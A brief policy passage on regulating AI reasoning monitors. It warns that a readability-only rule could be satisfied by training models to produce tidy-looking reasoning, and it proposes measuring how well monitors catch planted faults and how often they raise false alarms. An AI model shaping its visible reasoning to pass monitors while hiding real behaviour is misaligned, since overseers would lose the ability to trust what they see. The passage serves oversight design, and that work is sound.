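A rule that required only readability could backfire, because a company could comply by training its models to write tidy reasoning. A better rule would require evidence that monitors catch bad behaviour, such as how often they find planted faults and how often they raise false alarms.
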